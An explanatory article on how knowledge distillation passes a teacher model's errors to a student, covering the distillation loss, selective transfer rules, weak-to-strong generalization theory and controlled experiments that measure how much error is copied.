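# How knowledge distillation passes on a teacher's errors, and how selective transfer tries to prevent it

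## What distillation is and what it assumes about the teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used to make a model that is cheaper to run. Very large models, and ensembles that average the answers of several models, tend to be accurate but expensive to run. A small model that imitates them often does better than the same small model trained on the original data alone. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from R1. The student can also be as large as the teacher or larger, in which case imitating the teacher may help it little and could make it worse.

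Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed in 2006 that one small model could mimic a large ensemble, and called this "model compression". The name "distillation" and the recipe most people now use come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). In that paper's tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small network trained in the usual way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs.

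### The standard loss

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, first computes a score for each class. These scores are its logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely classes get a larger share.

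*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, a review by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), illustrates the result with a picture labelled "cat". The numbers below are the teacher's probabilities from that example, the same probabilities recomputed at temperature 2, and the probabilities of an invented student partway through training.

| | cat | fox | dog | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
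| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The teacher's full set of probabilities is called a soft target, while the label is a hard target because it identifies the right answer without giving any information about the other possible answers.

Training measures how far the student is from each target. For the label, the measure is the cross-entropy (CE), which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the true class, so it equals −ln 0.50, or 0.69. It would be zero for a student certain of "cat", and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the soft target, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum, over all classes, of the teacher's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability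 and the student's. At temperature 1 the sum is 0.27. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The standard distillation loss mixes the two:

L = (1 − α) · CE(label, student) + α · KL(teacher, student)

The CE term pulls the student toward the true answer, and the KL term pulls it toward whatever the teacher outputs. The mixing weight α sets how much weight the KL term gets. The student trains on the labels alone at α = 0 and on the teacher's outputs alone at α = 1. With α = 0.5, the example above has a loss of about 0.48.

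Notation varies between papers, mostly without consequence. Fang and colleagues write CE + λ·KL, which is the same loss up to an overall scale, with α = λ/(1 + λ). *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) uses the cross-entropy to the teacher's distribution instead of KL. This makes no difference to training, because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which is constant as long as the teacher is (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). When the temperature T is above 1, Hinton and colleagues apply it to both models in the KL term, leave the label term at 1, and multiply the KL term by T² to compensate for the weaker gradients at high temperature.

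The choice of α matters more. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the teacher. Kim and Rush tried 0.5 and 0.9 on machine translation and found 0.5 better. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues, 2026) set α to 1 for language models, so the students trained on the teacher's probabilities alone.

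### Why the probabilities of wrong answers seemed useful

Hinton and colleagues argued that when a teacher is nearly always right, what it adds to correct labels is how it ranks the wrong answers. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of mistaking it for a carrot. One handwritten 2 looks a bit like a 3 and another a bit like a 7. Soft targets keep these similarities, which hard labels discard, so each training example carries more information and the student can often learn from fewer examples.

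In one of their MNIST experiments, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. After they raised its built-in bias toward that class, it classified 98.6% of them correctly, though they chose the size of the correction by performance on the test set itself, which inflates the figure somewhat. The student had learned everything specific to 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

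This helped the student in the 2015 experiment because the teacher was right about 3s. If the teacher had been wrong about them, the same small probabilities would presumably have passed the error to the student, which had no labelled 3s to correct it with.

Similarity between classes accounts for only part of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite later work in which distillation acts partly as a regulariser that reduces the student's overconfidence, much as blurring the labels slightly would. A student can therefore improve without learning much that is specific to its teacher, so anyone measuring what passes from one model to the other has to separate the two effects.

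### Offline, online and on-policy distillation

In offline distillation, the teacher has finished training and does not change while the student learns from it, usually on a fixed set of examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls this the most widely used scheme. It is also the only practical one when the teacher is a commercial model that outsiders can reach only through an interface.

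Kim and Rush's sequence-level method is the offline version that matters most for language models. They train a teacher, have it translate every sentence in the training set using a search for high-probability outputs, and then train the student on those translations as if they were correct. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. The student is trained only on the text of the teacher's translations, without the teacher's probabilities or the reference translations. Kim and Rush found that the reference translations were often quite different from the teacher's. Nothing in the student's training data distinguishes the teacher's mistranslations from its good translations.

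Online distillation trains the models together. *Decoupled Knowledge with Ensemble Learning for Online Distillation* (2023) credits deep mutual learning with pioneering this approach. In deep mutual learning, several networks receive the same input in parallel, and each learns from the others. No teacher has been trained beforehand, so any network can pass errors to the others, and those errors can also disappear as training continues.

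In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and is then trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to address a problem with offline distillation, which trains the student on fixed examples. A language model conditions each token on those before it, so an early mistake takes the student into contexts that its training text never contained. The on-policy method produced 2.1 times as much improvement as the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares offline distillation to watching a grandmaster play and on-policy distillation to having a strong player grade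 each of your own moves.

"Online" and "on-policy" distillation are easy to confuse. In online distillation, the teacher is still training. In on-policy distillation, the student supplies the text, and the teacher is normally frozen, as it is in offline distillation. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) studies a hybrid in which developers store the student's answers and the teacher's scores once and then reuse them, so a single unreliable target can affect the student over many training steps.

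Training the student on its own text doesn't make the teacher more correct either. Thinking Machines say their training signal cannot be gamed, because a low divergence always means behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". That is a fair description, but it leaves the teacher as the only standard for what is desirable. Song and Zheng add that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake, a problem specific to this setting.

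### The assumption of equal trust

Offline distillation treats everything in the teacher's output as worth copying. The teacher is frozen, so it cannot improve when the labels contradict it. The mixing weight is the same for every training example, whether the teacher gets it right or wrong. No term in the loss compares the teacher with the label. The KL term measures how far the student is from the teacher, but not which of the two is closer to the right answer.

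Suppose the teacher's top two probabilities for the cat picture were swapped, so that it gave 0.72 to "fox" and 0.20 to "cat". The label term would stay at 0.69, but the KL term would rise from 0.27 to 1.11, and the student could lower it only by moving toward the teacher's mistaken distribution. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) explains in terms of gradients that the KL term pushes the student to give a wrong class appreciable probability wherever the teacher does.

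The label term gives limited protection against the teacher's errors. It pulls the student toward the true label with a fixed share of the loss, but it does not reduce the teacher's influence on examples where the teacher and the label disagree. This protection is absent when α = 1, when the data is unlabelled, or when sequence-level distillation uses only teacher-written text.

Fang and colleagues interpret the standard loss in Bayesian terms. They treat the teacher's prediction as a prior belief about the right answer, which the label then revises, and the mixing weight as the strength of that belief. Using a single weight therefore assumes that the teacher deserves the same confidence on every input. They conclude that the weight should ideally vary by input and be higher where the teacher is trustworthy.

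Trusting the teacher equally on every example was accepted partly because it did little harm in the original setting. Hinton's MNIST teacher made fewer than half as many errors as the small network trained alone, and both made few. Papers also tend to take the teacher as given; the survey *Knowledge Distillation* (2020) remarks that offline methods usually don't discuss how it was trained. Equal trust does more harm as the teacher gets worse relative to the student.

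### Three kinds of teacher fault

How much a teacher's errors harm the student probably also depends on their pattern, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. Fang and colleagues describe noisy, biased and miscalibrated teachers, and separately, teachers that become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Grouping the errors a little differently helps in tracing how they pass to a student.

Scattered mistakes have no common cause that a student could learn. For example, a teacher might misclassify one smudged 4 and one badly cropped cat but get most similar pictures right. The student also trains on the teacher's correct outputs for those similar pictures, so there is some chance that they will outweigh the mistakes.

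A blind spot is a kind of input on which the teacher is systematically wrong, often with high confidence. For example, a digit classifier might read every 7 with a crossbar as a 2. Because the teacher makes the same mistake each time, its examples teach the student a consistent false rule. According to *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026), such errors can be confident because ordinary training tends to produce overconfident teachers, whose "erroneous peaks" then pass to the student. Raising the temperature may not flatten these peaks enough.

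There are also topics the teacher never learned. Thinking Machines give the example of a company's internal documents. A model that has never seen them can only guess at their contents, however large it is. Its probabilities still form a valid soft target, and the standard loss weights them like any other. A developer may be able to detect the teacher's uncertainty if it shows in a flat distribution. A blind spot doesn't produce a flat distribution, and a language model that guesses fluently may not either.

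### What selective transfer can select

Selective transfer is any rule that drops, weights or corrects part of the teacher's signal instead of using all of it equally. For a language model, the standard loss averages evenly over every training example and every token position, and at each position it compares the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary. In Tavor and colleagues' scheme, a rule can act on whole examples, on token positions, or on answer classes, which for a language model are the possible next tokens.

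*JetCoRD* (2026), a method for classifying the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, weights whole examples. It multiplies each example's KL term by a weight that is zero if the teacher's top answer is wrong and otherwise grows with the teacher's lead over its second choice. Because that lead is never negative, the formula gives a correct teacher a weight of at least one half, even though the paper describes the weight as also going to zero when the teacher is hesitant. The weight is therefore mainly a test of correctness, and it requires the true label. *REDistill* (2026) also scales each example by the teacher's estimated reliability, but aims to go beyond checking the top answer.

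Selection by position chooses which tokens to train on within a single text. In a written solution to a mathematics problem, most tokens are routine, and Tavor and colleagues train only on the 20% of positions where the student's next-token distribution is most spread out. This rule selects the positions where the student is unsure, without checking whether the teacher is right at them.

A rule that selects among classes might keep only the teacher's most probable answers at each position and discard the rest. This saves computation and storage but, according to Tavor and colleagues, biases the training and leaves students poorly calibrated. A rule can also keep the example and correct the teacher's top few classes, as *Learning from imperfect teachers for low-resource acoustic generalization* (2026) does when the true label is missing from them.

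Many of these rules are meant to reduce the computation needed for training, so there is no particular reason to expect them to remove errors. Their effect also depends on whether they keep the label when they remove the teacher's signal. In Tavor and colleagues' general formula, switching off a position also removes the label term there. JetCoRD's weight applies only to the KL term, so if the loss also includes the labels, the student can still learn the right answer on examples where the teacher was wrong.

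## What the mathematics says about when errors are copied

The standard loss is simple enough that we can derive exactly which student output minimizes it on an example the teacher gets wrong. Predicting what the student will then do on new inputs is harder, and the existing results rest on assumptions that often don't hold for large networks.

### The pull toward a wrong class

Both terms of the loss compare the student with a target distribution q, which is either the label or the teacher's output. At temperature 1, the cross-entropy between q and the student can be written in terms of the student's logits z:

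−Σ_j q(j) · ln p_student(j) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_j q(j) · z_j

The gradient, or slope, of this expression with respect to the logit of class k is p_student(k) − q(k). The KL divergence differs only by a constant, so it has the same gradient. Weighting the label's gradient by 1 − α and the teacher's by α gives the gradient of the whole loss:

gradient for class k = p_student(k) − [(1 − α) · label(k) + α · p_teacher(k)]

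For a wrong class the label is 0, which leaves:

p_student(k) − α · p_teacher(k)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises a wrong class's logit whenever the student gives that class less than α times the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a wrong class 0.7 and α is 0.5, training moves the student's probability for that class toward 0.35. A student that gives the class 0.10 has a gradient of −0.25, so its probability rises. A student that gives it 0.50 has a gradient of +0.15, so its probability falls, which means that training with a mistaken teacher can still reduce a student's error.

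*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* derives the same formula and proposes it as a possible mechanism for the copying measured in its experiments. The paper does not claim that distillation always passes errors on.

### The best attainable output

The gradient is zero for every class at once only when the student's output equals this mixture:

(1 − α) · label + α · teacher

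The mixture minimizes the loss. If the teacher is wrong, the mixture contains part of its error, and a student that fits the training data perfectly will reproduce that part.

Suppose an example's true class is A, but the teacher gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1. The student's best possible output depends on α as follows.

| α | A | B | C | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A |
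| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | A |
| 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 | B |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | B |

The top answer switches where A and B have equal shares of the mixture, at (1 − α) + 0.2α = 0.7α. Solving for α gives 1 / (1 + 0.7 − 0.2), or 0.67. In general:

switching point = 1 / (1 + teacher's probability for its wrong answer − teacher's probability for the true answer)

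The switching point falls as the teacher becomes more confident in its mistake, from near 1 when it only just prefers the wrong answer to 0.5 when it is certain of it. So when α is below 0.5, no teacher error can change the top answer of the mixture, provided that the label is correct. The error still distorts the student's probabilities. At α = 0.5, the student in the example gives the wrong answer, B, a probability of 0.35.

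Without labels, α is in effect 1, and the best attainable output is the teacher's distribution with all its mistakes.

This calculation has limits even where labels exist. At temperatures above 1, the label term and the teacher term use distributions flattened by different amounts, so the best output is no longer a simple average. The calculation also treats each example separately, but a real student fits many examples with the same parameters, so fitting one can affect the others. On new inputs, the student has no label to correct it.

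### Scattered and systematic errors

A student that can learn only one answer for each group of similar inputs matches its teacher best by learning the teacher's most common answer in each group. If the true answer is A throughout a group and the teacher answers B on a random 20% of the examples, the student learns A and makes no errors in that group.

Now suppose the examples fall into five groups of equal size and the teacher answers B on every example in one of them. The teacher's accuracy is still 80%. The student learns A for four groups and B for the fifth, so it copies the teacher's full 20% error rate.

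More data helps only with the random mistakes. If a teacher is wrong at random on 20% of cases, the chance that it is wrong on most examples in a group is about 6% with five examples and about 0.04% with 25. In the group where the teacher is always wrong, the student learns B no matter how many examples there are.

Asking a teacher the same question several times has the same limit. For linear regression, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that averaging k of the teacher's responses to each input reduces the noise in the student's predictions in proportion to 1/k. But the average converges on the teacher's typical output, which may be wrong. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022) similarly shows that when only the teacher has labelled the data, the ordinary distillation objective tends to the student's true expected loss plus a bias term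 as the data grows. Suitable weights on the examples remove the bias term in the limit, which is part of the theoretical case for selective transfer.

Whether errors count as scattered depends partly on the student. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a teacher model is usually a fixed function of its input, so it makes the same mistake every time on the same example. Its errors are not random noise in the way that a careless annotator's might be. They resemble random noise only when the student cannot distinguish the examples the teacher gets wrong from their neighbours. A student with enough capacity to do so can copy the mistakes one by one. Large networks usually have that capacity, so the majority vote above applies to them only if something else, such as stopping training early, keeps them from fitting every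 target.

### The statistical account of soft targets

When an input is ambiguous, even a correct hard label leaves out how likely the other classes are. Suppose 70% of people would call a blurred picture a cat and 30% a fox. These true frequencies are the picture's Bayes probabilities. The dataset has only one label for the picture, which happens to be "cat" or "fox".

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, start with a teacher that outputs the exact Bayes probabilities. Suppose a student's loss on the blurred picture would be 0.5 with the label "cat" and 2.0 with the label "fox". Training on a hard label uses one of these two losses, depending on which label the picture happened to receive. Training on the Bayes probabilities always uses their weighted average, 0.95. Both methods are correct on average, but the second removes the randomness of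 the label. The researchers prove that using Bayes probabilities never increases the variance of the measured loss and usually lowers it, so the student needs fewer examples. In their simulations with known Bayes probabilities, the gain was largest for small training sets.

No real teacher knows the Bayes probabilities. For an imperfect one, Menon and colleagues bound the gap between the loss that the student minimises and the loss that matters:

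E[(R_distilled − R_true)²] ≤ V/N + C · (E‖p_teacher − p_Bayes‖)²

Here R_true is the student's expected loss on new data, and R_distilled is its average loss against the teacher's probabilities on N examples. V is the variance of that loss across examples, and C is a constant. Adding examples shrinks V/N but doesn't change the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the Bayes probabilities.

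That distance can be split into bias and variance. A teacher may be too simple to represent the right probabilities (bias), or it may have overfitted its training sample (variance). A more complex teacher usually has less bias and more variance, so a moderately complex teacher may be best. But the distinction hardly matters for a student with one fixed teacher, because both kinds of error stay in the targets however many examples the teacher labels.

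By this account, a good teacher needs good probabilities, not just high accuracy. Menon and colleagues tested this by distorting the Bayes probabilities of an artificial problem without changing the top answer. The resulting teachers were equally accurate, but the students of the distorted ones did worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

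The bound has several restrictions:

- It assumes a loss with an upper limit. Cross-entropy has none, although regularisation can impose one in practice.
- It assumes that teacher and student train on separate samples. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) gives a related bound, and according to Menon and colleagues its more careful procedure lets both models use the same data.
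- It is only an upper bound and may be loose, so a teacher with poor probabilities could still produce a good student. In one of their tests, the teacher's probabilities were best at temperature 2 but the student was best at temperature 3.

For large networks, the shared data is probably the most serious of these problems. A teacher that has memorised its training labels gives nearly hard targets on those examples, whatever its probabilities are on other data.

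*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) also objects that the account itself does not explain why minimising the distilled loss should raise accuracy. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) offers a partial answer by analysing the training steps. It finds that teachers closer to the Bayes probabilities make the student's training less noisy, and in its experiments their students were also more accurate. But the noise reduction is zero when each input has one definite answer. Nearly every handwritten digit does, so this effect probably explains little of the improvement that Hinton and colleagues found on MNIST.

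### Correcting the teacher from neighbouring examples

Lang and colleagues study how a student could be better than its teacher without seeing any true labels, which the results so far don't explain. They call the teacher's answers pseudolabels and distinguish two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on examples the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples the teacher didn't answer.

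The main example is a very crude teacher that classifies film reviews. It answers "positive" if the word "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", "negative" in the opposite case, and gives no answer otherwise. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, and then it learns nothing else. A student built on SentenceBERT, a model that represents sentences by their meaning, cannot copy the rule so easily. Suppose the rule labels a positive review "negative" because it calls a villain "horrible". The review's representation is still close to those of other positive reviews, most of which the rule labels correctly. To copy the mistake, the student would also have to get some of those neighbours wrong.

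The theorem makes this precise with two conditions. The student must be robust, meaning that it gives the same answer to neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of one review. The data must also have a property called expansion, which links correctly labelled examples to mislabelled ones. If expansion has strength c, any sufficiently large set that contains a share s of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share c·s of the mislabelled ones. The theorem needs this only for sets that the student's possible mistakes can produce. For a fully robust student that fits the pseudolabels reasonably well, the bound is then:

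student error ≤ d + e · (1 − 1.5c)

Here e is the teacher's error rate and d is the share of examples on which student and teacher disagree. With e = 0.20, d = 0.20 and c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 0.13. With no expansion, the bound is 0.40, the sum of e and d. The student is sure to make fewer errors than the teacher when d is less than 1.5·c·e.

Lang and colleagues measured these quantities on the film reviews, using a tighter version of the bound. The errors below are the worst from five training runs, measured on reviews for which the rule gave an answer.

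| True class | Expansion | Teacher error | Disagreement | Bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where the teacher was wrong three times as often and expansion was weaker, the student did slightly worse than the teacher. The bound correctly distinguished the two cases. On reviews for which the rule gave no answer, the student's highest error rates were 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.29 for positive ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

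Selective transfer creates such gaps when it drops the teacher's doubtful answers. The student can fill them if the dropped examples have enough neighbours with good labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the effect to examples that contain both a pattern easy enough for the weak teacher and a harder one that only the strong student can use. The student learns the harder pattern from those examples and applies it where the easy one is missing.

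The theorem's conditions fail if the teacher mislabels a whole region, because the examples inside it have no correctly labelled neighbours. A robust student is then likely to copy the error. The teacher must also be right more than half the time within each class or other group to which the theorem is applied.

A large network that has memorised every pseudolabel gives different answers to close neighbours, so it is not robust and the bound is of little use. Lang and colleagues allow for students that are robust only on average, which is more realistic. But finding the worst-case expansion exactly is intractable, so they estimated it with a heuristic, and only for a linear classifier on top of fixed SentenceBERT representations.

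### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a cleaner result for regression, where models predict numbers and the loss is the average squared difference. They call the student's remaining disagreement with its teacher after training the misfit, and prove:

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20, which is lower than the teacher's even though the student is never trained on the true labels.

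The proof is geometric. Picture every model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. Training picks the available student S that is nearest to the teacher W. The result needs the truth G to be available to the student too. It also needs the available models to form a convex set, which means that every point on a straight line between two of them is also available. Suppose the angle at S between the directions to G and W were less than 90 degrees. A small step from S toward G would then land on an available model that is nearer to W, which is impossible because S is already the nearest. So the angle is at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem gives:

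distance²(G, W) ≥ distance²(G, S) + distance²(S, W)

The left side is the teacher's error, and the right side is the student's error plus the misfit.

For a linear student, the misfit is exactly the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent. The student copies the rest. If the student can represent the whole error, the misfit is zero and the student does not improve on the teacher. So a more flexible student could copy more of its teacher's mistakes if the added flexibility lets it represent them.

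The misfit also means something different if the student cannot represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had a model with good representations teach one with poor ones, the misfit roughly matched the accuracy the student lost. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore a good sign only if there is independent reason to think the student can be right.

The researchers also relax the assumptions. If the student can come only within a squared distance ε of the truth, the bound gains an error term proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.01, that term is a constant times 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example above. Training on a limited number of examples adds further terms. These corrections showed up when the researchers predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fats. For all eight teachers, the student's error was higher than the teacher's error minus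 the misfit. The smallest such difference was 0.90, and that student's actual error was 1.07. Still, choosing the student with the smallest difference did identify the best of the eight.

Convexity holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. It generally fails when training changes the whole network, as distillation of language models often does. The original theorem also does not cover classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to cross-entropy, but only for a student that minimises KL(student, teacher). The standard distillation loss uses KL(teacher, student). They also concede that most practical model classes may not be convex, so they average the outputs of many classifiers, for example 100, on top of the same features. The guarantee then has an error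 term that shrinks as the number of classifiers grows.

### Blind spots in linear regression

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a setting in which the student copies some of the teacher's errors and filters out others. Teacher and student are linear models, each with its own set of features. The teacher trains on N labelled examples, and the student then trains on n examples labelled by the teacher. Both use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example and first learns the directions in feature space along which the data vary most.

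A blind spot is a direction that matters for the right answer but that the teacher's features cannot express. If the student can express it, training on the teacher's outputs leaves the student worse than training on the truth would, even with infinite data, because those outputs contain no information about that direction. The extra loss is half the squared length of the part of the truth that only the student can express. For example, if the truth has a coefficient of 0.6 along such a direction, the extra loss is ½ × 0.6², or 0.18.

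The result is different for error that comes from the teacher's limited training data. The student inherits all of this error in the directions it has learned, but at most a fraction 4δ² of it in the directions it has not yet learned, where δ is the threshold that separates the two. With δ = 0.1, that is at most 4%. If the right answer lies in a few strong directions, the student can learn those without inheriting most of this error.

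Wu and colleagues prove that such a student beats its teacher on average, given enough teacher-labelled examples. The proof assumes that both models can express the truth fully, which rules out blind spots, and that the truth lies entirely within a limited number of directions. The guarantee therefore covers the filtering of noise but does not show that the student can correct a systematic error.

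As the student trains for longer, it learns weaker directions and picks up more of the teacher's noise along them. In the researchers' simulations, the student's error was lowest partway through training. The same reasoning applies to self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which each round of self-distillation shrinks the coefficients of the fitted function further, which can reduce overfitting.

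Wu and colleagues justify the linear setting by arguing that very wide networks behave approximately like linear models with fixed features, and that fine-tuning language models sometimes does too. That approximation fails when training changes the features. The theorems also assume squared loss and a new example at every step, whereas language models usually train with cross-entropy and often see the same distillation data several times. A network that develops new features during distillation might learn to reproduce a teacher's blind spot more precisely, or might use knowledge from its earlier training to recover from it, and the linear theory does not predict which will happen.

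## Controlled experiments that measure how much error is copied

A student can make the same mistake as its teacher without copying it, because models trained on the same data tend to get some of the same examples wrong. To measure copying, researchers train a control student in the same way but without the real teacher's signal. They then count how many more of the teacher's mistakes the distilled student makes than the control does.

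### What agreement with the teacher measures

A student's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on new inputs. The simplest measure is the share of test examples on which both models give the same top answer. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, warn that this share can rise just because the student becomes more accurate. Suppose three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third agree on at most 60% of examples, while the second and third agree on at least 70%, although neither has learned anything from the third. As a control, they distil another student from an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general accuracy.

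In one experiment, the student copied almost all of the teacher's mistakes. The teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images, and it was right on about 85% of the test set. An identical network then learned from the teacher's outputs alone, on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these images, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of test images and the two models disagreed on less than 1%, so the student must have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's mistakes.

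Larger networks matched their teachers much less closely. When a 56-layer network taught another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed far below 99% even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training set. The student was at first more accurate than its teacher, but its accuracy fell as the extra images brought the two into closer agreement. When the teacher was an ensemble of three such networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly with agreement. Limited capacity cannot explain the mismatch when student and teacher have the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of it to training that stops short of the lowest attainable loss, which leaves the student different from the teacher even on the training examples. In practice, students may therefore copy fewer errors than they would if training fully minimised the loss.

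*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that some systematic departures from the teacher are desirable, whereas most theories of distillation assume that the student matches the teacher faithfully. Later evidence is mixed on whether fidelity to the teacher helps. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that when a network teaches an identical one on a small dataset, larger gains in agreement with the teacher go with larger gains in performance, though agreement never reaches 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and performance. It measures fidelity by how similar the models' written answers are, a looser test than counting identical predictions.

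None of these correlations separates agreement on the teacher's correct answers from agreement on its mistakes. Two students could have the same fidelity even if one had copied many more of the teacher's errors than the other.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025; also circulated as *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*) makes this separation. The study covers 4,189 models trained on images, audio and text. In most experiments, the student has the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher, so it could in principle match the teacher exactly.

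These experiments use two kinds of control student. One learns from the labels alone, with the same starting weights as the teacher but a different order of training examples. The other learns with the distillation loss, but a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability, replaces the teacher's output. This second student gets the softening effect of distillation but no information from a teacher. In a direct comparison, its results were almost identical to those of label smoothing, a standard technique that moves some probability from the true class to the others.

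For each teacher, the researchers trained ten students at each of the mixing weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They measured how often each student agreed with the teacher where the teacher was right and where it was wrong, then subtracted the figures for the best control.

The results on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, depended on how the teachers were trained. The first teachers had memorised their training pictures, reaching 99.98% accuracy. At α = 0.9, agreement on these teachers' errors rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers then trained new teachers on randomly distorted pictures, which are harder to memorise. The teachers' training accuracy fell to 84%, and agreement on their errors rose by about 12 points.

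This is a share of the teacher's errors, not of all test pictures. Overall agreement rose by only 6 points, from 80.4% to 86.4%.

The teachers that passed on more errors were also more accurate on new pictures. Training the first of the three teachers on distorted pictures raised its test accuracy from 60.5% to 63.9%. A memorising teacher gives nearly hard targets, so its student learns almost nothing specific to it, whether right or wrong. Test accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much error a teacher will pass to a student.

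The audio experiments fit this explanation. On recordings of spoken words, teachers with noticeable training loss passed errors to their students. On a set of urban sounds, one kind of teacher had almost no training loss and passed on very little error.

The largest effect outside the image experiments was in NanoGPT, a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At α = 0.9, agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 points on its errors, compared with just over 2 on its correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on errors disproportionately, as the loss gradient's pull toward wrong classes might suggest.

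### Student width and temperature

Wider students copied more from the teacher, especially its errors. The researchers used one NanoGPT teacher and varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At α = 0.9, agreement on correct answers rose about 2.4 times as much for the widest student as for the narrowest, while agreement on errors rose more than five times as much. A larger student is therefore not necessarily safer, which is consistent with the misfit bound.

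Raising the temperature reduced both kinds of transfer. The next figures are for a student half as wide as its NanoGPT teacher. Each rise is the largest at that temperature, measured against the best control. Each accuracy is the best among the three mixing weights.

| Temperature | Rise on teacher's errors | Rise on correct answers | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 points | 1.85 points | 57.5% |
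| 2 | 3.80 points | 0.85 points | 57.2% |
| 4 | 2.20 points | 0.11 points | 57.0% |

The control that learned from labels alone reached 57.1% accuracy. At temperature 4, the student copied about a third as much error but no longer gained any accuracy over the control. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a temperature of 2 also reduced error copying, but student accuracy at α = 0.9 fell from 70.3% to 67.8%. A higher temperature seems to weaken the teacher's influence in general, not just the influence of its mistakes.

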